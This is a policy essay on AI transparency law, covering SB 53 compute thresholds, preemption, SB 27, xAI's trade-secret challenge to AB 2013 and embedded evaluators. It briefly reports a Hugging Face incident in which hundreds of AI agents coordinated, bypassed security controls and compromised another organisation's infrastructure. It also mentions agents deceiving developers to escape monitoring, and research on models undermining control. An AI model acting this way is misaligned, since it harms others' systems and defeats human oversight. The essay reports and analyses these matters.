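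The table compares the four regimes. The Illinois column uses the Senate-passed text, with the dates of the signed law.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Same | Same | All general-purpose models, with more duties above 10<sup>25</sup> |
| **Full duties apply to** | Companies with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Any provider of a model with systemic risk |
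| **Public sees** | Safety framework; report on each deployed model | Same, with a more detailed framework | Same, plus a redacted audit | Summary of training content; some summaries about risk |
| **Officials alone see** | Internal-use summaries; incidents within 15 days | Internal-use summaries; incidents within 72 hours | Internal-use summaries; incidents within 72 hours | Technical documentation; full risk reports from signatories; serious incidents |
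| **Who routinely reads redacted passages** | Nobody outside | Nobody outside | The auditor | The AI Office, for signatories |
| **Who can act on an excessive redaction** | Attorney general, by suing | Attorney general, by suing | Attorney general, by suing; the auditor can report it | The AI Office |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
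| **Starts** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | August 2025; fines August 2026 |

Developers that sell in both Europe and the United States publish information about their training data because of European law and about catastrophic risk because of American law. California's SB 53 requires no disclosure about training data, which the state regulates separately through AB 2013. A reader who wants the fullest public account of a model therefore needs both the European and the American documents, and neither set includes the compute figure that determines which rules apply.

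### Does the threshold catch the right models?

In December 2026 that figure became a problem for the American laws. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, mentioned this in passing while responding to a proposal from OpenAI to pace AI development by how well models predict text. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute, according to a Chinese technology news story, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

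SB 53 might still cover these models if it counted computing that Anthropic left out. The statute adds the original training run to any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model can therefore cross the line after its release. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on pre-training and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> on reinforcement learning, then releases the model. Some months later it spends another 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> on an update:

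6 × 10<sup>25</sup> + 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> + 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> = 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

The updated model falls under the law, although the original did not. But this way of counting doesn't appear to bring most of the 2026 Claude models under SB 53. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites McCandlish's clarification that Anthropic's figure already includes reinforcement learning and other later training. Most of these models also appear to fall outside the New York and Illinois laws, which use the same method of counting.

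The statute is less clear about computing around a training run. It doesn't mention failed experiments, models that write training data, or the teacher in distillation, and on a plain reading it leaves them out. A developer could train a large internal model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, use its answers to train a smaller one with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and sell only the smaller one. The law would cover the internal model but not the one sold to customers.

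"Most" leaves room for exceptions. A reply to the LessWrong post argues that Kaplan's statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and probably Opus 5.5 too. If so, Anthropic is a large frontier developer under SB 53. Most of the law's duties still wouldn't apply to its other models, because they attach to the model and not to the company.

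| Part of SB 53 | Does it reach a smaller model from a company that also has a covered one? |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | No |
| Transparency report at deployment | No |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | No |
| Incident reports | The law encourages them but doesn't require them |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes |

The last row differs because the whistleblower chapter defines catastrophic risk in terms of any "foundation model", a term with no compute threshold. So a safety employee at a covered company can report a danger from a model that the company itself doesn't have to report on.

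Customers may not notice the gap for now, since developers often publish system cards even when no law requires them. But next year a company could publish much less about a model below the threshold without breaking SB 53.

McCandlish said that reliance on the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. A lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes hundreds of AI agents that coordinated, bypassed security controls and compromised another organisation's infrastructure. Even with a lower threshold, SB 53 would have required a report only if the agents had deceived their own developer to escape its monitoring, someone had been hurt, or the damage had been enormous.

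Outsiders had no good way to discover any of this. SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose their training compute, even to the state, so each company works out in private whether the law applies to it. McCandlish accepted that publishing the figure would reduce Anthropic's competitive advantage but thought the issue had become too important to keep the figure secret. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can ask developers for the number.

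Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and AB 1, a new Californian bill that would amend SB 53, adopts it. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. This makes the proposal more credible than a request to regulate other companies. Under the earlier example's assumptions about chips, a 90-day run needs about 32,000 chips to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations and about 3,200 to reach 10<sup>25</sup>. The lower threshold would cover many more models, but it too will become less effective as algorithms improve. If, hypothetically, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability threefold each year, they would offset a tenfold reduction in the threshold in about two years.

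McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much they speed up research. But a company can't be sure of a model's abilities until the model exists, whereas it knows how much compute it plans to use before training starts. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to take this into account when it recommends changes to the law's definitions, and to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, though only the Legislature can adopt them.

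The EU's combination of a numerical threshold and Commission discretion looks sounder than either test alone. Companies can tell in advance whether they meet the threshold, and the Commission can add a dangerous model that falls below it. California could achieve part of this by extending SB 53's duties to all of a covered company's foundation models, as the whistleblower chapter already does. It would need to exempt weak models, or companies would have to write reports on dozens of harmless ones.

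Kaplan's figure is also, according to backslashN, "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. A plan to publish algorithms while watching only the largest data centres works only if nobody can do much harm with those algorithms on smaller ones. If frontier models need less compute, monitors have to watch more data centres.

### The federal drafts

The Trump administration favours replacing the state laws with a federal one, but Congress had not done so by early December 2026. The main proposal is a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Newsweek, the draft would create a federal framework and preempt, or override, state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The preemption would last for three years after enactment. Nobody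 has formally introduced the draft, and the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

How much state law it would displace depends on what "development" means. A duty to publish a safety framework seems to regulate development, but a report due when a company offers a model to customers arguably regulates sales. Companies and states would probably have to settle this in court. SB 53 already includes a provision that it doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

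If Congress passed the draft unchanged in July 2027, preemption would last until July 2030. Illinois's audit duty starts in January 2028, so if that duty counts as regulating development, the country's first compulsory audits would come more than two years late or not at all.

Under a federal framework, companies would save some work with a single report, and people outside the three states would gain rules made by their own representatives. Whether anyone would learn more about AI depends on what the framework made companies disclose. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, suggests that the state laws could serve as a blueprint. It finds that the more ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law. A federal law copied from those would include the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold unless Congress changed it.

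The states have prepared for a narrower federal law. If the federal government creates an equivalent system for reporting incidents, California can let companies use it instead of the state's. New York can do the same but requires a copy of each report. The Illinois bill, as passed by the state Senate, accepts a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits.

### SB 27

California lawmakers introduced a group of AI bills on 7 December 2026, without waiting for Congress. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that they include a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans. One of the bills, SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, combines transparency requirements with limits on computing resources, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (2026), which reports that Senator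 Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented it together.

According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's reading of SB 27, the bill would cap the share of a company's compute that goes to AI research and development, set a minimum for spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models for AI research. It could also lead to limits on how fast or how far AI abilities may advance, with the government deciding where those limits move. The bill includes a monthly report.

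A company that takes a large risk can comply with SB 53 as long as it describes the risk honestly and follows its own framework. Under SB 27, the same description could prove a violation, so a company close to a legal limit would have a stronger motive to distort its figures, and the state would need some way to check them.

Enforcing the cap on the share of compute used for AI research would require detailed information. Suppose a company uses 30,000 of its 100,000 chips for AI research, and the state sets a cap of 25%. The company could buy 20,000 more chips to serve customers, which would lower its research share to 25% (30,000 ÷ 120,000) without reducing its research. It could also relabel some research as product work. To catch this, an official would need to see how the company classifies its computing jobs, which is the kind of internal information rivals would most like to have. A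 detailed monthly report should therefore go to the state in confidence, with a much rougher version for the public.

Mowshowitz supports the bill but says he would not have endorsed anything like it a year earlier, when he would have worried more about clumsy enforcement. He now considers self-improving AI close enough to justify that risk. The bill also has some support inside the industry, including from Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as Roon, has mixed feelings because of the caps on the share of compute.

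SB 27 is also more vulnerable to preemption than SB 53. A limit on the compute a company devotes to AI research clearly regulates model development, so if Congress adopted the federal draft as written, SB 27 would probably be among the first state laws preempted.

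## When can a company refuse to disclose because the information is a trade secret?

Courts, like Congress, could override a state disclosure law. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has asked a court to block AB 2013, California's law on training data, as unconstitutional. xAI argues that the law would force it to publish trade secrets. SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois largely avoid that argument by letting developers black out trade secrets themselves. AB 2013 has no such exception, so a company that wants to withhold information the law requires has to rely on the US Constitution.

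### Two tests that most training facts could pass

*New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) sets out the two tests for a trade secret. The information must be secret, meaning that the company protects it and the public doesn't already know it. It must also be commercially valuable because competitors don't have it. Information can meet both tests even if the public needs it.

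Almost any unpublished fact about training could meet both tests. Weights and algorithms are obvious examples, and Hattingh, a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, adds compute, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work. Suppose a developer spends $20 million learning that a certain kind of synthetic data makes its models worse. A rival that knew the result could save the $20 million. Even the fact that a company is working on a particular ability could qualify. In other industries, companies have claimed fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients and staff diversity figures as trade secrets.

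Courts set some limits on what a company can claim as a trade secret. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, notes that a company can more easily claim a specific recipe than a general description, because a general description gives rivals less to copy. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reversed a $40 million verdict in a dispute between two manufacturers. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Holds DTSA Plaintiffs Must Prove Their Trade Secrets Were Not* (2026), the court held that a company suing under the federal trade-secret statute must prove that others could not readily work out its secret by proper means. By that standard, a data centre's size would be a weak trade secret if anyone can estimate it from satellite images.

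These limits only matter once somebody goes to court, however. Until then, a company can treat a doubtful secret as a real one.

### What AB 2013 asks for and what companies published

AB 2013 applies to developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use, whether free or paid, and reaches back to systems released since January 2022. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a legal blog post that reprints much of the court's ruling on xAI, lists the 12 topics that each summary must cover:

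- the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when it collected the data and when it first used them;
- the number of data points, which can be a range, and their types;
- whether the data include intellectual property, personal information or aggregate consumer information;
- whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why;
- how the data serve the system's purpose, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

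The law exempts some systems for security, aircraft and national defence. It sets no penalty of its own, but the state could probably sue under its general law against unfair competition.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries name no specific datasets. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes OpenAI's summary as covering public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI also says it began collecting data around 2018. It describes its systems together, which makes it hard to tell how one model's data differ from another's. xAI's summary lists similarly broad categories, including public internet data and third-party material. An illustrator could not use any of these summaries to find out whether a model was trained on a particular drawing, and the law doesn't expressly require a list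 that would show this.

xAI posted its summary on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued. It calls the summary a precaution that reveals no trade secrets, and says the state might demand more. California did not rule out taking action against xAI, so the court accepted that the company faced a real enough threat to bring the case.

### xAI's three claims

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the court to stop California from enforcing AB 2013 while the case continued. It made three constitutional claims.

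The first argument rests on the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. xAI says the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets and therefore property. For example, many developers train models on court websites, so a developer that finds a less obvious source of legal documents has an advantage until its rivals learn of it.

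xAI argues that publication would be a *per se* taking, like the seizure of a piece of land, because a trade secret is worth nothing as a secret once everyone knows it. In that case the court would not need to weigh the public benefit. xAI also makes a more conventional argument, that the law is a regulatory taking. Here a court considers the economic damage, the character of the government's action, and whether the company could reasonably have expected to keep its secret when it invested. Hattingh knows of nobody who has won a *per se* claim over a trade secret and doubts that xAI will be the first, since a developer can say that it filters its data without describing the filter.

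xAI's second claim is that AB 2013 compels speech. The First Amendment protects a choice to stay silent, even about facts, and xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny. California would then have to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. xAI says consumers care about how well a model performs, which its model cards already report, and that only competitors have the expertise to use details of the datasets.

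Finally, xAI says AB 2013 is too vague to follow. The law doesn't define "dataset", and xAI says it can't tell whether a "high-level summary" means 100 words or 100 pages.

### Why the judge refused

Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on 4 March 2026. To get one, xAI had to show that it would probably win the case, and he found that it had not done so on any of the three claims.

| Claim | Main reason it fell short | What could still help xAI |
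|---|---|---|
| Taking of property | xAI described the industry in general and did not identify secrets of its own | Evidence that its sources or cleaning methods are unusual |
| Compelled speech | The summaries are probably commercial speech, which gets less protection | Evidence that they are of little use to consumers, or that the law asks for too much |
| Vagueness | The list of topics explains what a summary must contain, and xAI uses the word "dataset" with ease | Evidence on what the legislature meant and how the industry uses the terms |

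On the property claim, PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI had not even alleged that its datasets were unique, or much larger or smaller than its competitors'. A company in this position faces a real difficulty because it must describe a secret to protect it, but it can do so in confidence. xAI's own motion cites cases in which courts used protective orders to keep AI training data out of public view.

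The speech claim came closest to succeeding. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, a law that makes a company tell the public something usually faces strict scrutiny unless it concerns commercial speech. Bernal thought AB 2013 probably concerned commercial speech because it helps people choose between products. Someone with medical questions, for instance, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. He therefore applied the intermediate test from *Central Hudson* (1980), which requires the state to show that its law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

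Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win the speech claim, because later evidence might show that the summaries are of limited use. His decision leaves AB 2013 in force without settling whether it is constitutional.

The vagueness of the published summaries helps California against xAI's property claim but hurts it against a second claim, that the law does not directly advance a substantial interest. If a few broad categories satisfy the law, no company has to give up a trade secret. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that the property claim would be even weaker if the attorney general accepted OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries as sufficient. But customers learn very little from such summaries, which strengthens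 the second claim. If California required companies to name individual datasets, the public would learn more, but xAI would have a better case that it was losing property.

### Compelled facts and the *Zauderer* case

Bernal considered a test that would have been easier for California to pass, from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. The Court held that states could require lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services to disclose that a client who lost might still owe court costs. It reasoned that an advertiser has only a minimal interest in withholding "purely factual and uncontroversial information" that keeps customers from being misled.

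A list of data sources also looks factual, and Bernal said he might be inclined to agree. He chose the intermediate test because the Supreme Court has rarely applied *Zauderer* beyond misleading advertisements, and nobody had accused xAI of misleading anyone. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argues that courts should apply a more relaxed test to laws that spread accurate information about commercial products.

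Sokhansanj warns that xAI's narrow reading of *Zauderer* could endanger laws that go beyond training data, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and ordinary financial, environmental and health disclosure requirements. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, which largely answers the objection that the state is taking their property. But redaction would not protect the law from a First Amendment challenge, because developers must still publish a safety framework, and that is compelled speech whether or not the framework contains a secret.

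### The appeal

xAI appealed, and MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the state's reply that the summaries are "classic commercial speech". The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. The trial court has paused its own proceedings, and developers must still publish their summaries in the meantime.

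Forrest's question is fair. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) gives the example of a carmaker's private opinion of a competitor's vehicle. Customers might like to know that opinion, but few people would want a state to be able to demand it. One possible limit is the rule that consumer curiosity alone does not justify compelled speech. xAI replies that courts can't distinguish curiosity from a desire for useful information. A state could answer by showing what decision each required fact would help someone make. That is easy for the date when data collection ended, since users can use it to judge how current a model's knowledge might be, but harder for the number of data points.

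The Ninth Circuit recently split another disclosure law in this way. Nine days before the xAI hearing, it let California require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the state from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The court might likewise accept some of AB 2013's 12 topics and reject others.

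The Supreme Court may eventually settle this question. Bernal relied heavily on a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision that upheld an Oregon law on drug prices, and the drug industry has asked the Supreme Court to review it. Scherer (2026) reports in *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions* that the justices asked the federal government for its views in June. xAI filed its brief in support of the drug companies because a ruling for them could undermine both the speech and the property reasoning behind AB 2013.

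### What a company could reasonably expect

The leading case on trade secrets as property is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto gave the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides, some of it under a promise of secrecy. Congress later allowed the agency to publish such data to protect people or the environment from unreasonable risk. The Supreme Court held that publishing the data covered by the promise would be a taking, because Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that the agency would keep it secret. Monsanto had no such expectation for data it submitted after the law changed.

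In 2002 the First Circuit went further and struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of tobacco products if doing so could reduce risks to public health. Although nobody had promised Philip Morris secrecy, the court inferred a reasonable expectation of it from the long American practice of letting tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret.

The Ninth Circuit was less sympathetic to the drug companies, and the two sides disagree about how much it decided. PhRMA (2026), the industry's trade group, reads the decision to mean that companies in a "highly regulated" market can never expect their trade secrets to stay secret. The State of Oregon's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) describes a narrower ruling, that possible future publication doesn't invalidate the whole law.

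| Information | Why the company did or did not expect secrecy | Was publication a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Monsanto's data, submitted under a promise | The government had promised it | Yes |
| Monsanto's data, submitted after the law changed | The law now allowed disclosure | No |
| Philip Morris's ingredients | American law had long allowed secrecy | Yes |
| Oregon drug companies' price reports | They had chosen a heavily regulated market | No, at least for the law as a whole |

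xAI began developing its models in early 2023. A legislator introduced AB 2013 in January 2024, and the governor signed it that September. If dates decide the matter, xAI has its best argument for Grok-1, which it released in November 2023. The argument is much weaker for Grok-3 and Grok-4, which came out in 2025, when xAI already knew what the law would require. The dates might not separate the models neatly, though, because data that xAI collected in 2023 may also have trained the later ones.

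California argues that any AI company should have expected more regulation. xAI answers that no trade secret would be safe under that argument, and points out that Monsanto won despite working in a heavily regulated industry. Hattingh finds the state's position reasonable. California already requires disclosures about the chemicals in cleaning products and cookware, and summaries of AI training data had no long tradition of secrecy, because nobody had written them before.

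### How a promise made now could limit later laws

For the same reason, Hattingh worries about laws that fully protect trade secrets. Suppose California requires developers in 2029 to publish their methods of testing for catastrophic risk, even if those methods are trade secrets. A developer could argue that it had invested in them since 2026 under SB 53, which expressly let it keep them secret. The state might have to pay compensation or exempt the older methods. That would be an odd result, because the report that led to SB 53 used the tobacco industry's secrecy as a warning.

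The problem should shrink over time. Under *Monsanto*, the old promise would not protect methods that a company developed after the new law, and AI methods lose their commercial value quickly. A state could also offer companies something in exchange for voluntary disclosure, such as protection from certain lawsuits. But lawmakers tend to tighten rules after an accident, and people would then most want to examine the older methods.

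### Hattingh's two repairs

Hattingh proposes two changes to laws like SB 53. One is a public-interest limit on redactions. A developer could not withhold a trade secret if disclosure was "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about a catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. The developer could still redact the passage for another valid reason, such as security. The law could also expressly exempt model weights.

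For example, a developer might invent a cheap and effective safety test that any competitor could copy from the basic idea. SB 53 would allow it to redact the whole description, leaving readers unable to judge the result. Hattingh's rule would require it to look first for another way to inform them, such as publishing the test's error rate, and to reveal the idea only if no alternative was adequate. The weakness of Hattingh's rule is that a company could relabel a commercial secret as a security risk.

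The other change would let the state challenge a redaction. The developer would send the attorney general its redactions and the reasons for them, and the attorney general would assess them. Before ordering any change, the attorney general would give the developer a hearing and a chance to suggest a different disclosure. The developer would then publish the revised document. Hattingh doubts that private auditors could do this job, because developers choose them and they may lack the interest or expertise to settle a disputed claim.

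Similar rules already exist for chemicals. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' rules on fracking can make a company justify its claim to secrecy, and under the federal rules the public can petition for a challenge. California also denies trade-secret protection to certain "health and safety data". Oregon's drug-price law closely parallels the public-interest limit. PYMNTS reports that the state may publish a trade secret only if it finds that doing so serves the public interest. The Ninth Circuit upheld the law 2–1. If the Supreme Court reverses that decision, Hattingh's first repair will be much harder to defend.

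### When a wrong ruling cannot be undone

Developers have a strong reply to both proposals. A court can later order publication of something an official wrongly let a company keep secret, but it can't make competitors forget what they read because an official wrongly ordered publication. As xAI puts it, "the cat is out of the bag once disclosure occurs". Compensation is a poor remedy too, because nobody can say with confidence what a training method would have earned had it stayed secret, and xAI says California offers no way to claim it.

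Suppose a method is worth $200 million to its owner as a secret, and officials wrongly order disclosure in 5% of disputes. The expected loss from each dispute is $10 million, and a small developer with one valuable method might not survive a wrongful order. This risk is a good reason to demand more than a vague public benefit before ordering disclosure. The First Circuit took a similar view when it wanted Massachusetts to show "more than a possible beneficial effect".

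The argument is weaker when the secret concerns a serious danger. If a company hides the fact that its model can help someone build a biological weapon, later publication won't help the people the weapon has already killed. Wrongly forcing disclosure and wrongly allowing secrecy can then both do permanent harm, so choosing between them requires comparing how likely and how severe each harm is. xAI's warning is more persuasive against AB 2013, whose summaries seldom involve such a danger, than it would be against a rule about safety tests.

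A state could reduce the risk by keeping a disputed passage secret until the courts have ruled, but this would delay disclosure. Almost a year after xAI sued, the courts had not made a final decision even on whether to block AB 2013 temporarily, and a new model can replace the one in dispute in that time. Hattingh's procedure would at least give the attorney general the full text from the start, so that someone outside the company could look for an urgent danger during the lawsuit.

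## Can outsiders check a developer without learning its secrets?

An official has to learn the secret to judge a disputed passage. To try to keep the secret from spreading, a developer can instead let a few trusted people examine its confidential material and publish their conclusions, or use cryptography and special hardware to prove one fact while hiding the rest. AI companies began seriously trying the first approach in autumn 2026, but much of the second is still at the prototype stage.

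### METR at Anthropic

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, therefore wants evaluators to work inside the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised something similar.

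Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement, with METR, on 15 October. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

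METR decides what to publish. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can't veto a report but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

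An earlier METR project shows how much redactions can remove. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or about half a year of one person's work. The evaluators interviewed roughly 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

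METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers can't check much of its reasoning. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. For this project it could redact anything non-public, a much broader right than the one it described in October. METR did publish a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

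A British parliamentary committee then asked about the redactions. On 4 December, Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee either the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. The committee had to rely on METR's word, even though its members were elected representatives with a direct interest in the findings.

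### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. The four assessors, each with its own assignment, are Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit laboratory that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (which analyses what happens inside models). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

| Assessor | What it may see | Who publishes | What may be withheld |
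|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | METR | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Apollo, in two reports | Confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions |
| METR at OpenAI | Samples from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR | Confidential information |
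| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models and their raw reasoning; selected alignment tests | Transluce | Non-public information; all results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Goodfire, though its main readers are OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the methods their developers use to align and control them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose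 the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Transluce has the tightest restriction. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it will have six weeks of access from early December, including to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish anything it finds about that model. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a serious finding about an internal model would reach the people who oversee the company but not the public or, under this agreement, a regulator.

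Transluce calls this access "not comparable" to an employee's. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on a pre-approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

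These limits matter because a company's documents mostly cover questions that somebody thought to ask, while a conversation with an engineer can reveal a problem the assessor had never considered. The formal confirmation rule helps guard against employees' mistakes and rumours, but it also gives OpenAI a say over evidence that could embarrass it.

### Can people who depend on a company judge it?

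In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The last point applies to all of these arrangements. Transluce can ask for more access, for example, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce's main protection is its right to publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusal affected its conclusions. That right discourages refusals, but a company with a serious problem to hide might refuse anyway.

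Assessors may also come to share a company's outlook or depend on the company for their work. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its research assessment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI either, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends.

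Some other evaluators have larger commercial interests. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a reason to want customers to feel confident about AI. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work for OpenAI and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

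Some evidence suggests that METR can still disagree with its host. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic could have left that out. METR has not yet published a finding that required the company to stop using a profitable model, which would be a harder test.

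Bringing in outsiders also creates new ways for secrets to leak. METR (2026) reported two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterward.

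Six more people add little to the risk of a leak at a company with thousands of employees. The greater danger is probably an evaluator that works for several competitors. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and someone who has seen how one company solved a problem can't forget it when assessing the other. OpenAI's protocols include a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These measures protect secrets, but they could also shrink an already small pool of qualified assessors.

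*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a problem that better security and stricter independence would not solve. An auditor can normally check a company's accounts against established accounting rules, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. Cotra therefore worries that "verifying" and "auditing" are premature, and wants the evidence made public so that researchers can develop standards.

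METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration illustrates her point. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and was 1.4 times when METR included models from other developers. Lorica (2026) still considers the central finding significant in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A reader who wants to know whether 1.4 or 2 is the better figure needs the underlying evidence. Trusting METR completely wouldn't help much, because METR is unsure how to interpret that evidence. Confidential assessment works better for a narrow question, such as whether a company ran a test it had promised to run.

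### Bank examiners and AB 1

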